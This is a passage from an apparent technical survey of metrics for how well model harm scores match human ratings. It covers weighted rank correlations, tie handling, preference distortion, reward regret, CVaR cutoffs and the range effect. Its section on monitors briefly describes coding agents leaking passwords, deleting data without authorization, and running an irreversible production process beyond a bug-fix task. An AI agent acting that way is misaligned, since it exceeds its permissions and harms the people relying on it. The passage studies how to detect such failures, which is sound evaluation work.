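RBO requires choosing a value of *p*. The tail-blind model gets 0.03 with a *p* of 0.8, 0.14 with 0.9 and 0.73 with 0.99. It seems natural to base *p* on how many items someone will read. For a reviewer who reads 50 transcripts, *p* would be 0.98, and the tail-blind model's RBO would be 0.58. The reviewer would see 40 of the 50 transcripts that people consider worst but miss the ten very worst. The score still sounds moderately good because RBO gives credit for the overlap at depth 50 regardless of which items overlap.

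Evaluators should therefore choose the weights before seeing any results and justify them by how the ranking will be used. Reporting results under a second weighting, either steeper or flatter, takes little extra work and shows whether the conclusion depends on the first. A later section covers how a developer could exploit known weights.

### Weighting both ends

A metric weighted toward the harmful end gives little weight to the other end, which matters if the same ranking is used both to avoid the worst responses and to select the best ones. Coolen-Maturi proposed three coefficients that emphasize both ends. In the simplest, the evaluator picks a number *w* between 0 and 1. Positions in the top half get scores of −*w*, −*w*², −*w*³, ... counting from the top, and positions in the bottom half get *w*, *w*², *w*³, ... counting from the bottom. The coefficient is Pearson's *r* on these scores.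 Unlike the top-down correlation, it reaches −1 for a complete reversal.

With *w* = 0.3, swapping the middle two of the six acts gives a score of 0.985, while swapping either the two worst or the two mildest gives 0.777. The metric separates errors at the ends from errors in the middle, but it again gives Models A and B the same score, which undoes the main benefit of weighting for a test of harm. It also puts half the weight on the safest items, where raters often have nothing to distinguish.

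The choice of *w* matters as much here as the choice of weights did above. The tail-blind model scores −0.02 with *w* = 0.9 and 0.81 with *w* = 0.99.

A more flexible scheme lets the evaluator emphasize any part of the list. *Weighting by Tying* (Henzgen and Hüllermeier, 2023) assigns each pair of neighboring positions a number from 0 to 1 for how different they should count as. The difference between two distant positions is the sum of these numbers along the way, up to a maximum of 1. A pair of items whose positions hardly differ is treated as mostly a tie, and the metric then applies gamma to the untied portion.

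Weighting the gaps between positions could suit a safety decision well. If a team will block the ten worst items, the evaluator can set the gap after position 10 to 1 and all other gaps to 0, so that only the cutoff matters. The tail-blind model then gets −1. But gamma leaves out tied pairs, which can inflate the score. Suppose a model's top ten contains only one of the people's top ten. That item forms 981 concordant pairs with the items outside both top tens, while the nine items the model missed and the nine it wrongly included form 81 discordant pairs. The score is (981 − 81)/(981 + 81) = 0.85, even though the model missed nine of the ten worst items. For a single cutoff, it's better to report how many of the worst items the model found.

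### A score that rests on few items

Weighting makes the score depend on fewer judgments. Among 1,000 items, the pairs that include at least one of the ten worst make up 2% of all pairs but carry 40% of the weight in Vigna's metric with human weights. In RBO with a *p* of 0.9, the first ten positions determine about 86% of the score. The weights are meant to do this, but as a result a mistake in the human ordering can distort the score more. If raters wrongly put one harmless item in position 1, a model that ordered all 1,000 items correctly would get a weighted tau of only 0.73, compared with an ordinary tau of 0.996.

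Chance also affects the score more when the weight is concentrated at the ends of the ranking. Coolen-Maturi simulated random orderings to find how high her two-tailed coefficient can go without real agreement. With 100 items, the top 1% of random scores started at 0.234 for *w* = 0.9 and at 0.495 for *w* = 0.1. When *w* is 0.1, the first and last positions carry about 99% of the score, so a random ordering gets nearly 0.5 if it places just one of those two items correctly, which happens about 2% of the time.

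The scores of random orderings have a variance of 1/(*n* − 1) whatever the value of *w*. But with heavy weights, most random orderings score close to zero and a few score very high, so an evaluator who judges a steeply weighted score by the usual bell-curve formula can mistake one lucky placement for real agreement.

### How each metric treats ties

Vigna handles ties as tau-b does, with weights in place of counts. He assigns positions to items tied in one list by their order in the other.

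Weighting toward the harmful end also reduces how much ties among harmless items lower the score. In the earlier example, people rated 90 of 100 transcripts harmless. A model that ranked the ten harmful ones on top in the correct order, but gave the harmless ones slightly different scores, would have a tau-b of only 0.44 but a weighted tau of 0.78 with human weights. The weighted score is higher because pairs of harmless transcripts make up 81% of all pairs but carry only 39% of the weight.

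The original tau-AP has no rule for ties. *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) develops two versions that do, and the R package *ircor*, available on CRAN, includes both. As with tau, the *a* version gives the average score over all ways of breaking the ties and is suited to comparing a ranking with a reference. The *b* version corrects for the information lost to ties and is suited to comparing two rankings of equal standing.

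Software for the top-down correlation handles ties inconsistently. Theers's *tdcc*, another R implementation, ignores them. WaveMetrics, a maker of data-analysis software, tells users to repeat the rank, entering 1, 2, 2, 4 when the second and third items tie. But the short formula on its page is valid only without ties. Applied as written to two identical lists with those ranks, it gives 1.43, although a correlation can't exceed 1. A safer method is to give tied items the average of the Savage scores for the positions they fill and then compute Pearson's *r* directly. For her coefficients, Coolen-Maturi suggests breaking ties at random, which preserves the coefficients' chance distribution but adds noise.

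RBO has three treatments, which Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, match to different meanings of a tie:

- RBO-w places all tied items at the top position of their group, as sports rankings do. It fits items that are really equal.
- RBO-a averages over all possible orders of the tied items. It fits ties that hide an unknown order, such as those from a coarse scale.
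- RBO-b also assumes an unknown order but corrects for the lost information, so that a list compared with itself gets 1.

A model that exactly copied people's scores for the 100 transcripts would get 1 under RBO-w and RBO-b, but 0.88 under RBO-a with a *p* of 0.9. RBO-w is the better choice here because the 90 harmless transcripts really are equally harmless.

Corsi and Urbano also tested what happens when software breaks the ties. Among pairs of search rankings with ties, how the ties were handled changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 12% of cases. In simulated lists with many more ties near the top, it did so in about 70%. Sorting tied documents by their identifiers inflated the scores because it put them in the same artificial order in both lists. Sorting tied transcripts by file name would inflate an evaluator's scores in the same way.

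### The metrics compared

| Metric | What it rewards | Treatment of ties | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-b | The right order for any pair | Leaves out pairs tied in both lists; a tie in one list lowers the score's size | Barely registers errors on a small harmful tail |
| Spearman's rho | Small differences in position anywhere in the list | Tied items share their average position | Treats errors at the harmful and harmless ends alike |
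| Weighted tau | The right order for pairs that include an item near the top | Like tau-b, with weights | Changes greatly with the source and steepness of the weights |
| Tau-AP | The right items above each item in the model's list | Two later versions, *a* and *b* | Can rate a model highly after it buries the worst items |
| Correlation of Savage scores | Similar positions for items near the top of either list | No standard rule; averaging the scores works | Doesn't reach −1 and can't tell missed harms from false alarms |
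| Rank-biased overlap | The same items near the top of both lists | Three versions, for different meanings of a tie | Depends on *p* and has no fixed value for chance agreement |
| Coolen-Maturi's two-tailed coefficient | Similar positions for items at either end | Breaks ties at random | Can't tell an error at the harmful end from one at the harmless end |
| Henzgen and Hüllermeier's scaled gamma | The right order across gaps that the evaluator chooses | Leaves out tied pairs | Can be high when the model finds only one of the worst items |

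## Is the right order enough when some harms are far worse than others?

A model can rank every outcome correctly and still choose badly when it has to weigh risks. Suppose three outcomes have true harms of 0, 1 and 1,000, and a model assigns them 0, 1 and 2. The order is correct, so tau, rho and pairwise accuracy are all 1. Now suppose the model has to choose between a certain harm of 1 and a gamble with a 1% chance of the worst outcome and a 99% chance of no harm. The model's values give the gamble an expected harm of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so the model takes it. The true expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, ten times the certain harm. The model would take the gamble at any chance of the worst outcome below 50%, although any chance above 0.1% makes the gamble worse than the certain harm.

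No metric that uses order alone can detect this. If the model had assigned 1,000 to the worst outcome, it would have refused the gamble, but its ranking, and therefore its score, would have been the same. The weights in the previous section don't help, because they depend only on an item's position.

The right order is enough if every option has a known outcome and the system only has to pick the least harmful one, but not if the system has to add up harms across possible outcomes, as here, or across different people or tasks.

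One partial remedy is to rank gambles as well as outcomes. If the 1% gamble is added as a fourth item, it belongs between the harms of 1 and 1,000, but the model ranks it between 0 and 1. One of the six pairs is then discordant, and tau falls to 0.67. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a consistent ranking of all possible gambles determines the outcomes' relative values, apart from the choice of zero point and unit. An evaluator could therefore in principle measure the sizes of harms using only comparisons, though people find small probabilities hard to judge.

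### Can people say how much worse?

The calculation above treats "1,000" as a meaningful quantity, but human harm scores may not support such arithmetic. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), people eligible for jury service judged personal injury cases. They largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's actions were and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were erratic. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) had reported the same contrast for cases about dangerous products, where judgments were fairly uniform on a scale from 0 to 6 but extremely unpredictable on a dollar scale with no upper limit. Sunstein attributes the noise to "scaling without a modulus", meaning that people have no shared sense of what the points on the dollar scale stand for.

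Even when dollar figures are steady, they may also fail to reflect the size of a harm. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argue that such answers express attitudes and are insensitive to scope, or how much is at stake. Someone appalled by both one death and a thousand may give similar figures for each. Criminologists have tried to build scales of crime seriousness by asking people for numbers proportional to how serious each crime seems, but Parton, Hansel and Stratton (1991), in *Measuring Crime Seriousness*, describe theoretical and methodological limits of these scales.

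This is a serious objection to treating a rater's 1,000 as a measurement. But raters using a scale from 0 to 6 cannot record that one harm is a thousand times worse than another.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that people can give usable estimates of how much better one answer is than another. It first proves that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model a developer would prefer. Suppose each of two models gives the better answer to one of two prompts, and two developers agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any such method picks the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them. In the paper's illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, a gain of 100, while the other wins two of the three comparisons by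 improving two less important answers by 0.2 each.

The researchers then asked labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another. In 401 tests, a labeler judged two models that differed on only three prompts, and also said which model was better overall. A method that used the amounts chose the labeler's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a method that used only the comparisons. The two methods disagreed 48 times, and the method that used the amounts chose the preferred model in 91.7% of those cases.

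No money changed hands, and each test compared a labeler's dollar amounts with that same labeler's overall preference. The experiment therefore shows that the amounts reflect each person's own priorities, but not that a given amount means the same thing to different people.

Many decisions don't require knowing exactly how bad each harm is. In the opening example, the certain harm is the better choice as long as the worst outcome is more than 100 times as bad as the certain harm, so the decision is the same whether a rater says 300 or 30,000. An evaluator can report whether a model's choices remain right across the range of severities that raters consider plausible. Evaluators can also count some harms, such as deaths or lost money, without asking for ratings.

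### What is lost when people only compare

Voting theorists study a related problem. A ballot records which candidate a voter prefers but not by how much, so the winner may be much worse for voters on average than another candidate. Theorists measure this loss with *distortion*, which is the highest average utility any candidate would give voters divided by the average utility the winner gives them, in the worst case.

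Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the idea to language models trained on people's comparisons. They assume that each user gives each response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers response *x* to response *y* with probability

P(*x* beats *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))))

where *u* is the user's utility and a larger β means more consistent choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, applied to each user separately.

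For example, let β be 5, and suppose one of many possible responses contains a warning about a drug allergy. For 20% of users, the warning is worth 1 and every other response is worth 0. The other 80% find the warning a nuisance, so for them it is worth 0 and every other response is worth 0.1. The average utility is 0.20 for the warning and 0.08 for any other response, yet the warning and every other response each win almost exactly 50% of their comparisons. If each user makes only one comparison, the data look like coin flips, so no method can identify the warning as better on average.

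This happens because the formula flattens strong preferences. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of a choice only four times as far from 50%. Gölz and colleagues use an example of this type to prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is 2.53 for β = 5 and close to β/2 for large β. One method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats on average. RLHF, the training method from the earlier section, does worse. For large β its distortion can be at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β if the trained model has to stay close to the original.

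The result also applies to public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. Gölz and colleagues show that a lower-ranked model on such a leaderboard can be about β times as useful to the average user as the top one.

These are worst cases, and real losses can be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees and trained on one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-off group of users, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the best single choice for that group would have given it 28% more utility. A method that took group membership into account reduced this to 1.08. They also prove that distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favorite response, so comparisons are a good guide where people agree on what is best.

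Comparisons reveal more about how strongly people prefer one option to another when their choices are somewhat inconsistent. Brodkey and colleagues note that choices that always follow utility don't reveal how strong a preference is. That matters for serious harms, since hardly anyone hesitates over whether poisoning a town's water is worse than cutting in line. Whitfill and Slocum make the same point about correcting a spelling mistake in one response and removing dangerous medical advice from another. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. The strengths that Lei and colleagues fitted to their students' choices are therefore a sound way to get an order, but an evaluator shouldn't read them as amounts of harm.

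### Comparing rewards by what they would cost

A more direct approach is to ask how much harm could result from following the model's scores instead of the true ones. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) does this for reward functions, which assign a number to each thing a system might do. A *policy* is a rule for choosing acts. If the learned reward rates policy B at least as highly as policy A, the *regret* of switching from A to B is the true value of A minus the true value of B.

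In the opening example, the model scores a certain harm of 1 and a 50% chance of the worst outcome as equally bad. Their true expected harms are 1 and 500, so choosing the gamble gives a regret of 499, about half of the range from 0 to 1,000.

The plain distance between two reward functions doesn't predict regret. Doubling every reward produces a large distance but changes no decision, while a function with tiny values is very close to its exact opposite. STARC therefore compares functions in three steps:

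1. Remove differences that can't affect the order of policies, such as a constant added to every reward.
2. Divide each function by a measure of its overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. Because policies can involve chance, this requires much more than ranking all outcomes in the same order. The researchers prove that the worst-case regret, as a share of the true reward's range, lies between two constant multiples of the distance, so it is low if and only if the distance is small.

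For the three outcomes above, the steps are to subtract each list's mean, divide by the square root of the sum of squares, and measure the distance between the results. The distance is 0.52, where 0 means that the lists are equivalent and 2 that they are opposite, and it corresponds to a Pearson's *r* of 0.87. So a measure that uses size detects the problem, but a reader used to correlations would probably call 0.87 good, even though the model could choose a policy that loses half the range.

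Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier measure based on Pearson's correlation. Estimates are less reliable in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of 0, probably because sampling noise could only increase it. The tested rewards still came out in the expected order. Measuring regret also requires a true reward, which an evaluator of human values has only in part.

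A low average error can still leave a large regret. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that when the average squared error is ε, some true rewards lead to a regret of order √(C × ε), where C depends on how well the data cover the system's possible behavior. Because of the square root, reducing the error a hundredfold reduces this part of the regret only tenfold.

### When a score triggers an action

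Many monitors act on a cutoff, as *Bloom* does at 7, so the score itself has to be right. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 language models as judges of 2,904 records of AI coding agents at work. The researchers had inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorized deletions into real sessions, and each judge graded severity from 1 to 10.

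Apollo Research used Spearman's rho for tasks such as finding the 50 worst records, where a ranking is enough. It used mean absolute error, the average gap between the judge's grade and the reference grade, for tasks such as reviewing every record that scores above 8. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best single judge by rho (0.90), and GPT-5.5 was the best by mean absolute error (0.90 of a grade). Those two judges were close on both measures, but other judges had clear biases. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to grade too severely, and Claude models tended to be lenient.

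A bias that affects all records equally doesn't lower rho, but it can change which records reach a cutoff. In one record, an agent was asked only to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production process that made hard-to-reverse changes to data. The reference grade was 8. Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, Opus 4.8 a 5 and GPT-5.5 a 7, so with a cutoff at 7, only GPT-5.5 of the three would have flagged it. But GPT-5.5 also gave a 7 to a record with a reference grade of 2, in which the agent had saved a website token that was public by design.

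A good order is still valuable because a consistent bias is easier to correct than a bad ranking. If a judge always scores two points too low, the evaluator can lower the cutoff by two points. If the judge scores a harmless record above a harmful one, no cutoff can catch the harmful record without also flagging the harmless one. Rho therefore roughly indicates how well a judge could do after calibration, while the mean absolute error describes how well it does now.

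Averaging grades can help too, but only if the judges' biases differ. Averaging repeated runs of the same judge cancels its random errors but not its bias. The average of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had a rho of 0.91 and a mean absolute error of 0.85. Apollo Research chose this pair using the same data, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. The reference grades also came from language models, in an elaborate process that used information about which failure the researchers had inserted. These grades matched the researchers' judgment in 99 of 100 records they checked by hand.

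Mean absolute error has the same weakness as tau at the harmful end. Only 45 of the 2,904 records had the top grade of 10. If a judge gave each of them a 5, its mean absolute error would rise by less than 0.08.

### Measures that use the size of errors

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) introduced ADA-Met, a simple measure of how far off each answer is. Eleven language models estimated what share of people would agree with each of 400 moral rules of thumb, choosing among five options from under 1% to over 90%. ADA-Met numbers the options from 0 to 4 and averages the distance between the model's answer and the most common human answer, so a perfect match scores 0. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.73 to 0.84 with a plain question, but 2.37 to 2.56 when the question included a description of each option.

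A model that always answers one step too high would get an ADA-Met of about 1 even if its order were perfect. But ADA-Met weights all steps equally, so if the five options were levels of harm, confusing the two mildest would change the score as much as confusing the two worst.

Weighting each pair by the size of the difference makes mistakes about large differences count more than mistakes about small ones. Whitfill and Slocum trained one language model on comparisons and another on how much people would pay for the better response. The two models chose the preferred response in 51.1% and 51.6% of new pairs, practically the same. When the researchers weighted each pair by what people would pay, the figures were 52.8% and 56.7%, because the second model was right more often on pairs where the better response was worth more to people. It did worse on pairs that differed only in style.

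The Pairwise Difference Pearson, described in the section on ties, also gives more weight to large differences. In tests with artificial errors, Dilanni and Deutsch found it robust to random noise but sensitive to a single extreme score. They suggest inspecting the scores for outliers and capping them. But capping a genuine harm of 1,000 at 10 would remove the information the measure is supposed to use, so an evaluator should check the most extreme human scores individually before capping any.

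For a monitor with a cutoff, the most useful report is often a table of misses by severity, with the false alarms beside them. Here is an invented example with 2,000 records and a cutoff at 7:

| True severity | Records | Flagged | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 40 | 28 | 30% missed |
| 7–8 | 200 | 180 | 10% missed |
| 1–6 | 1,760 | 88 | 5% false alarms |

The monitor classifies 94% of the records correctly but misses 30% of the most severe ones. The last row matters because a monitor that flagged every record would have no misses.

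Partial AUC covers a range of cutoffs instead of one. As the cutoff falls, a monitor catches more harmful records and raises more false alarms. Ordinary AUC averages the share of harmful records caught over all false-alarm rates, while partial AUC, in a common scaled form, averages it only over the rates that reviewers can handle. Suppose one monitor ranks 60% of harmful records above every harmless one and scatters the rest at random, while a second ranks all harmful records just below the top 10% of harmless ones. The second has the higher AUC, 0.90 against 0.80. But if reviewers can handle false alarms on at most 1% of harmless records, the first has a partial AUC of 0.60 and the second has 0. Like the tail statistic that Gui and colleagues used for best-of-N, partial AUC concentrates on the part of the ranking that someone will act on. It still uses only the order of the records, so it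 can't distinguish a missed harm of 1 from a missed harm of 1,000.

### Limiting the average of the worst cases

The measures so far compare a model's judgments with people's. For a system that acts, an evaluator can also measure the harm its actions cause. For rare disasters, the worst cases matter more than the average, and two measures from finance describe them. *Value at risk* (VaR) at 95% is the level of harm that 95% of cases don't exceed. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 95% is the average harm in the worst 5% of cases.

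The gamble in the opening example is harmless in 99% of cases, so its VaR at 95% is 0, which makes it look safer than a guaranteed harm of 1. But its CVaR is 200, because a fifth of the worst 5% of cases have a harm of 1,000.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use CVaR to set a cutoff for a machine score that only partly agrees with people's ratings. Their method needs no retraining:

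1. Draw a sample of prompts and have the language model write several responses to each.
2. Have people rate the harm of every response, and have the machine score them too.
3. For each possible cutoff, keep the responses that the machine scores below it, and record the worst human rating among those kept for each prompt. If none are left, the system declines to answer, which counts as zero harm.
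4. Estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings over all prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
5. Choose the highest cutoff at which the estimate plus the margin stays within the chosen limit, provided that it also does so at every lower cutoff.
6. In use, generate responses to a new prompt until one scores below the cutoff.

For 95% confidence, the margin in step 4 is 1.645 times the estimate's standard error. As the number of prompts grows, the probability that the true CVaR is within the limit becomes at least 95%. This holds no matter how poorly the machine's scores agree with the human ratings, because the human ratings determine the cutoff.

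The researchers tested the method on 10,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, using LLaMA 2 7B to generate 40 responses to each. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the cutoff and the rest to check it. The average CVaR stayed within the limit in all settings. To save money, they used scores from Detoxify, a program that rates toxicity, instead of collecting new human ratings. For the machine ratings, they used versions of Detoxify retrained on skewed data.

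Three of these versions had Spearman correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the "human" scores. The lower the correlation, the more responses the system had to generate before it found one below the cutoff. With calibration, however, poor rank agreement did not make the system more harmful.

The guarantee assumes that new prompts come from the same population as the sample, which fails if users start looking for prompts that produce harmful answers. It also assumes that declining to answer is harmless, which isn't true when someone asks how to treat a poisoned child. The theory also requires ratings to have an upper limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a disaster on one prompt in 100,000 would raise the CVaR at 90% by at most 0.0001, so the system could meet its CVaR limit without preventing any such disaster. Finally, averaging the ratings makes sense only if their sizes are meaningful, which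 brings back the objection from the studies of juries.

### How many severe cases does a test need?

All these measures need examples of severe harm, and most test sets have few. Apollo Research had 45 records at the top grade and warns that conclusions about judges at that level rest on few examples. A judge with a true miss rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^45 chance of missing none of them. That chance is still 5% when *p* is 6.4%, so a perfect result on 45 records is compatible with a judge that misses about one top-grade record in 15.

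Comparisons between judges are also uncertain. If one judge misses three of the 45 and another misses none, a difference that large would arise by chance one time in four between two equally good judges.

By the same shortcut, an evaluator needs 300 severe cases without a miss to support the claim that the miss rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to support the claim that it is below 0.1%. In a collection with Apollo's share of top-grade records, getting 300 severe cases would require about 19,000 records. But Apollo inserted its failures deliberately. If such a failure occurred in one of every 10,000 real sessions, finding 300 would require about three million sessions.

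A correlation within the harmful tail also needs many cases to be informative. When two orderings are unrelated and have no ties, 95% of Kendall's tau values fall between about −0.5 and 0.5 with ten items, −0.2 and 0.2 with 45, and −0.13 and 0.13 with 100. Tau can't be calculated for Apollo's 45 top records because they all have a reference grade of 10, which leaves no reference order to compare with.

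CVaR can mislead in a small sample because it averages only the harms that the sample contains. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to a disaster, 90% of samples of 1,000 prompts contain no such prompt, so their CVaR does not reflect that risk.

Evaluators can increase the number of severe cases by writing them or by inserting them into real records, as Apollo did. This makes it practical to measure the miss rate at the top grade, and evaluators can estimate separately how common such cases are in use. But catastrophic failures are hard to insert plausibly, which is why Apollo had only 45, and a judge that catches invented failures may still miss real ones that look different.

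## How far do the test items and the human raters decide the score?

Apollo Research inserted severe failures into its test records because real sessions contain so few. Adding extreme items also makes the list more varied, which raises almost any judge's score because items that are far apart are easy to put in order. This is called the *range effect*.

Suppose a model's harm score is the human score plus an independent error. If the human scores have a standard deviation of *s* and the errors have one of *e*, Pearson's *r* between the model and people is

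r = s / √(s² + e²)

With an *e* of 10 points, *r* is 0.45 when *s* is 5, 0.71 when it is 10, 0.89 when it is 20 and 0.97 when it is 40. The model is equally accurate in all four cases. Tau and rho rise in the same way.

### Weak systems and outliers

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined two rankings of 75 search systems from a TREC contest. One was based on human judgments of whether the passages the systems found were relevant to the queries, and the other on judgments by UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model. The tau between the two rankings was 0.89, but it fell to 0.84 when Clarke and Dietz dropped the 15 weakest systems.

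The drop seems small, even though more than a third of the pairs in the test were very easy to rank correctly. The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, of which about 153 must have been discordant to give a tau of 0.89. Without the 15 weak systems, the remaining 60 had about 142 discordant pairs. The 1,005 pairs that included a weak system therefore contained only about 11 discordant ones.

Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, and the system that UMBRELA ranked first came fifth by human judgment. Chance may explain some of this disagreement, because people had judged only 27 queries and the best systems scored close together. But the 0.51 is more relevant than the 0.89 to a researcher who wants to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

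Outliers distort Pearson's *r* even more. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020), an older study, removed translation systems whose human scores were far from the rest. BLEU scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human one. For English to Kazakh, removing two of 11 systems lowered BLEU's Pearson correlation with human scores from 0.85 to 0.58. For English to German, removing two of 22 systems lowered the correlation for another scoring program, YiSi-2, from 0.92 to −0.01.

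Tau is much less vulnerable to a few outliers. If two lists order 20 systems in unrelated ways but both put the same two outliers below all 20, in the same order, tau is only 0.18. However, dropping outliers can hide a mistake. For Gujarati to English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 without the outlier, a poor system that most of the programs had scored too highly. In a test of harm, the outlier might be the one catastrophic item.

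### Lists of good and bad acts

Tests of values often contain groups of easy items. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety datasets contain too many clear extremes, such as graphic violence and plainly harmless requests. Suppose a list has 20 good acts, 20 neutral ones and 20 bad ones. A model that ranked the three groups correctly but gave every act within a group the same score would rate a minor theft as no better than a murder, yet it would have a rho of 0.94 and a tau-b of 0.82.

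Real models can show a milder form of this. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two ChatGPT models predicted people's average ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. One model gave only nine different scores and the other gave 16, while the human averages had 57 different values.

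Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested what produces such correlations. They took 30 of the 464 scenarios on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's, and changed a few letters or words in each to alter its meaning. In one, a person who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did so "to shave him". The researchers randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

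People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. The table gives the results for all 30 scenarios. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

| Rater | Average change in rating after rewording | Pearson's *r* with people, original scenarios | Pearson's *r* with people, reworded scenarios |
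|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

A model needed very little moral knowledge to reach a correlation of 0.99 on the original scenarios. People's average ratings were all either at most −1.96 or at least 2.40. A scorer that gave −1 to every bad act and +1 to every good one would also have reached 0.99.

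The range effect also explains some of the drop after rewording, because people's average ratings of the reworded scenarios were closer together, with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 2.9. But the formula above implies that a correlation of 0.99 would have fallen only to about 0.95 if the models' errors had stayed the same size, so most of the drop came from the models' failure to follow the change in meaning.

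Some of the new scenarios are odd (in one, a person closes an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in). The models are also old, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models would perform. But the method is useful for any test of values, because two items that share most of their words but differ morally show whether a model is responding to more than familiar phrases.

### Pooled agreement and choices within a prompt

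Differences between prompts can inflate a correlation just as differences between acts can. Suppose people rate two responses to a request for a birthday poem 5 and 10 for harm, and two responses to a request for a poison recipe 85 and 90. A model rates the same four responses 10, 5, 90 and 85. It reverses the order within each pair, so it picks the more harmful response to both requests, yet Pearson's *r* over the four responses is 0.99. Tau is 0.33, but with 100 such prompts it would also reach 0.99 if the model still reversed every pair of responses to the same prompt but ordered all responses to different prompts correctly.

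*Pooling* means computing one correlation over the responses to all prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured what pooling can hide. Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference labels that came with the data.

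The pooled correlation was 0.47. But using GPT-5's scores to choose which of the four responses to keep gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Much of the agreement was about which prompts had good responses overall. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference labels. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, leaving only the differences that matter for choosing between responses, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores, so it tied two-thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt.

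The relevant comparisons would make up a tiny share of a pooled tau. The 20,000 responses form about 200 million pairs, and only 30,000 of these are pairs of responses to the same prompt.

The range effect appeared in this experiment too. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four.

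Landesberg then tested five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled *r* | *r* within prompts | Share of the possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Ranking the judges by pooled correlation gave the same order as ranking them by the gain they captured. A developer who used the correlation only to choose a judge would have chosen well, but would have had little idea how much that judge would help. Landesberg also considers pooled figures suitable for comparing whole models across many prompts.

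Asking GPT-5 to choose between two responses, instead of scoring each separately, cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs and raised the share of the gain captured in best-of-2 from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a best-of-4 test with a fixed budget, scoring responses separately worked better than comparing them.

In best-of-N, a single language model usually writes all the responses, so they tend to be more alike. Landesberg tested this setup on only 24 prompts, using GPT-5.2's labels as the reference. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured 2.2% of the possible gain. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but the result is a good reason for developers to measure agreement within prompts on their own model's responses.

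### The noise ceiling

Human ratings also limit how high a score can go. The *noise ceiling* is the agreement that one group of people reaches with another. It depends heavily on the size of the groups, because averaging cancels some of the raters' individual noise. If two people's ratings have a correlation of *r*, the averages of two separate groups of *k* people have an expected correlation of

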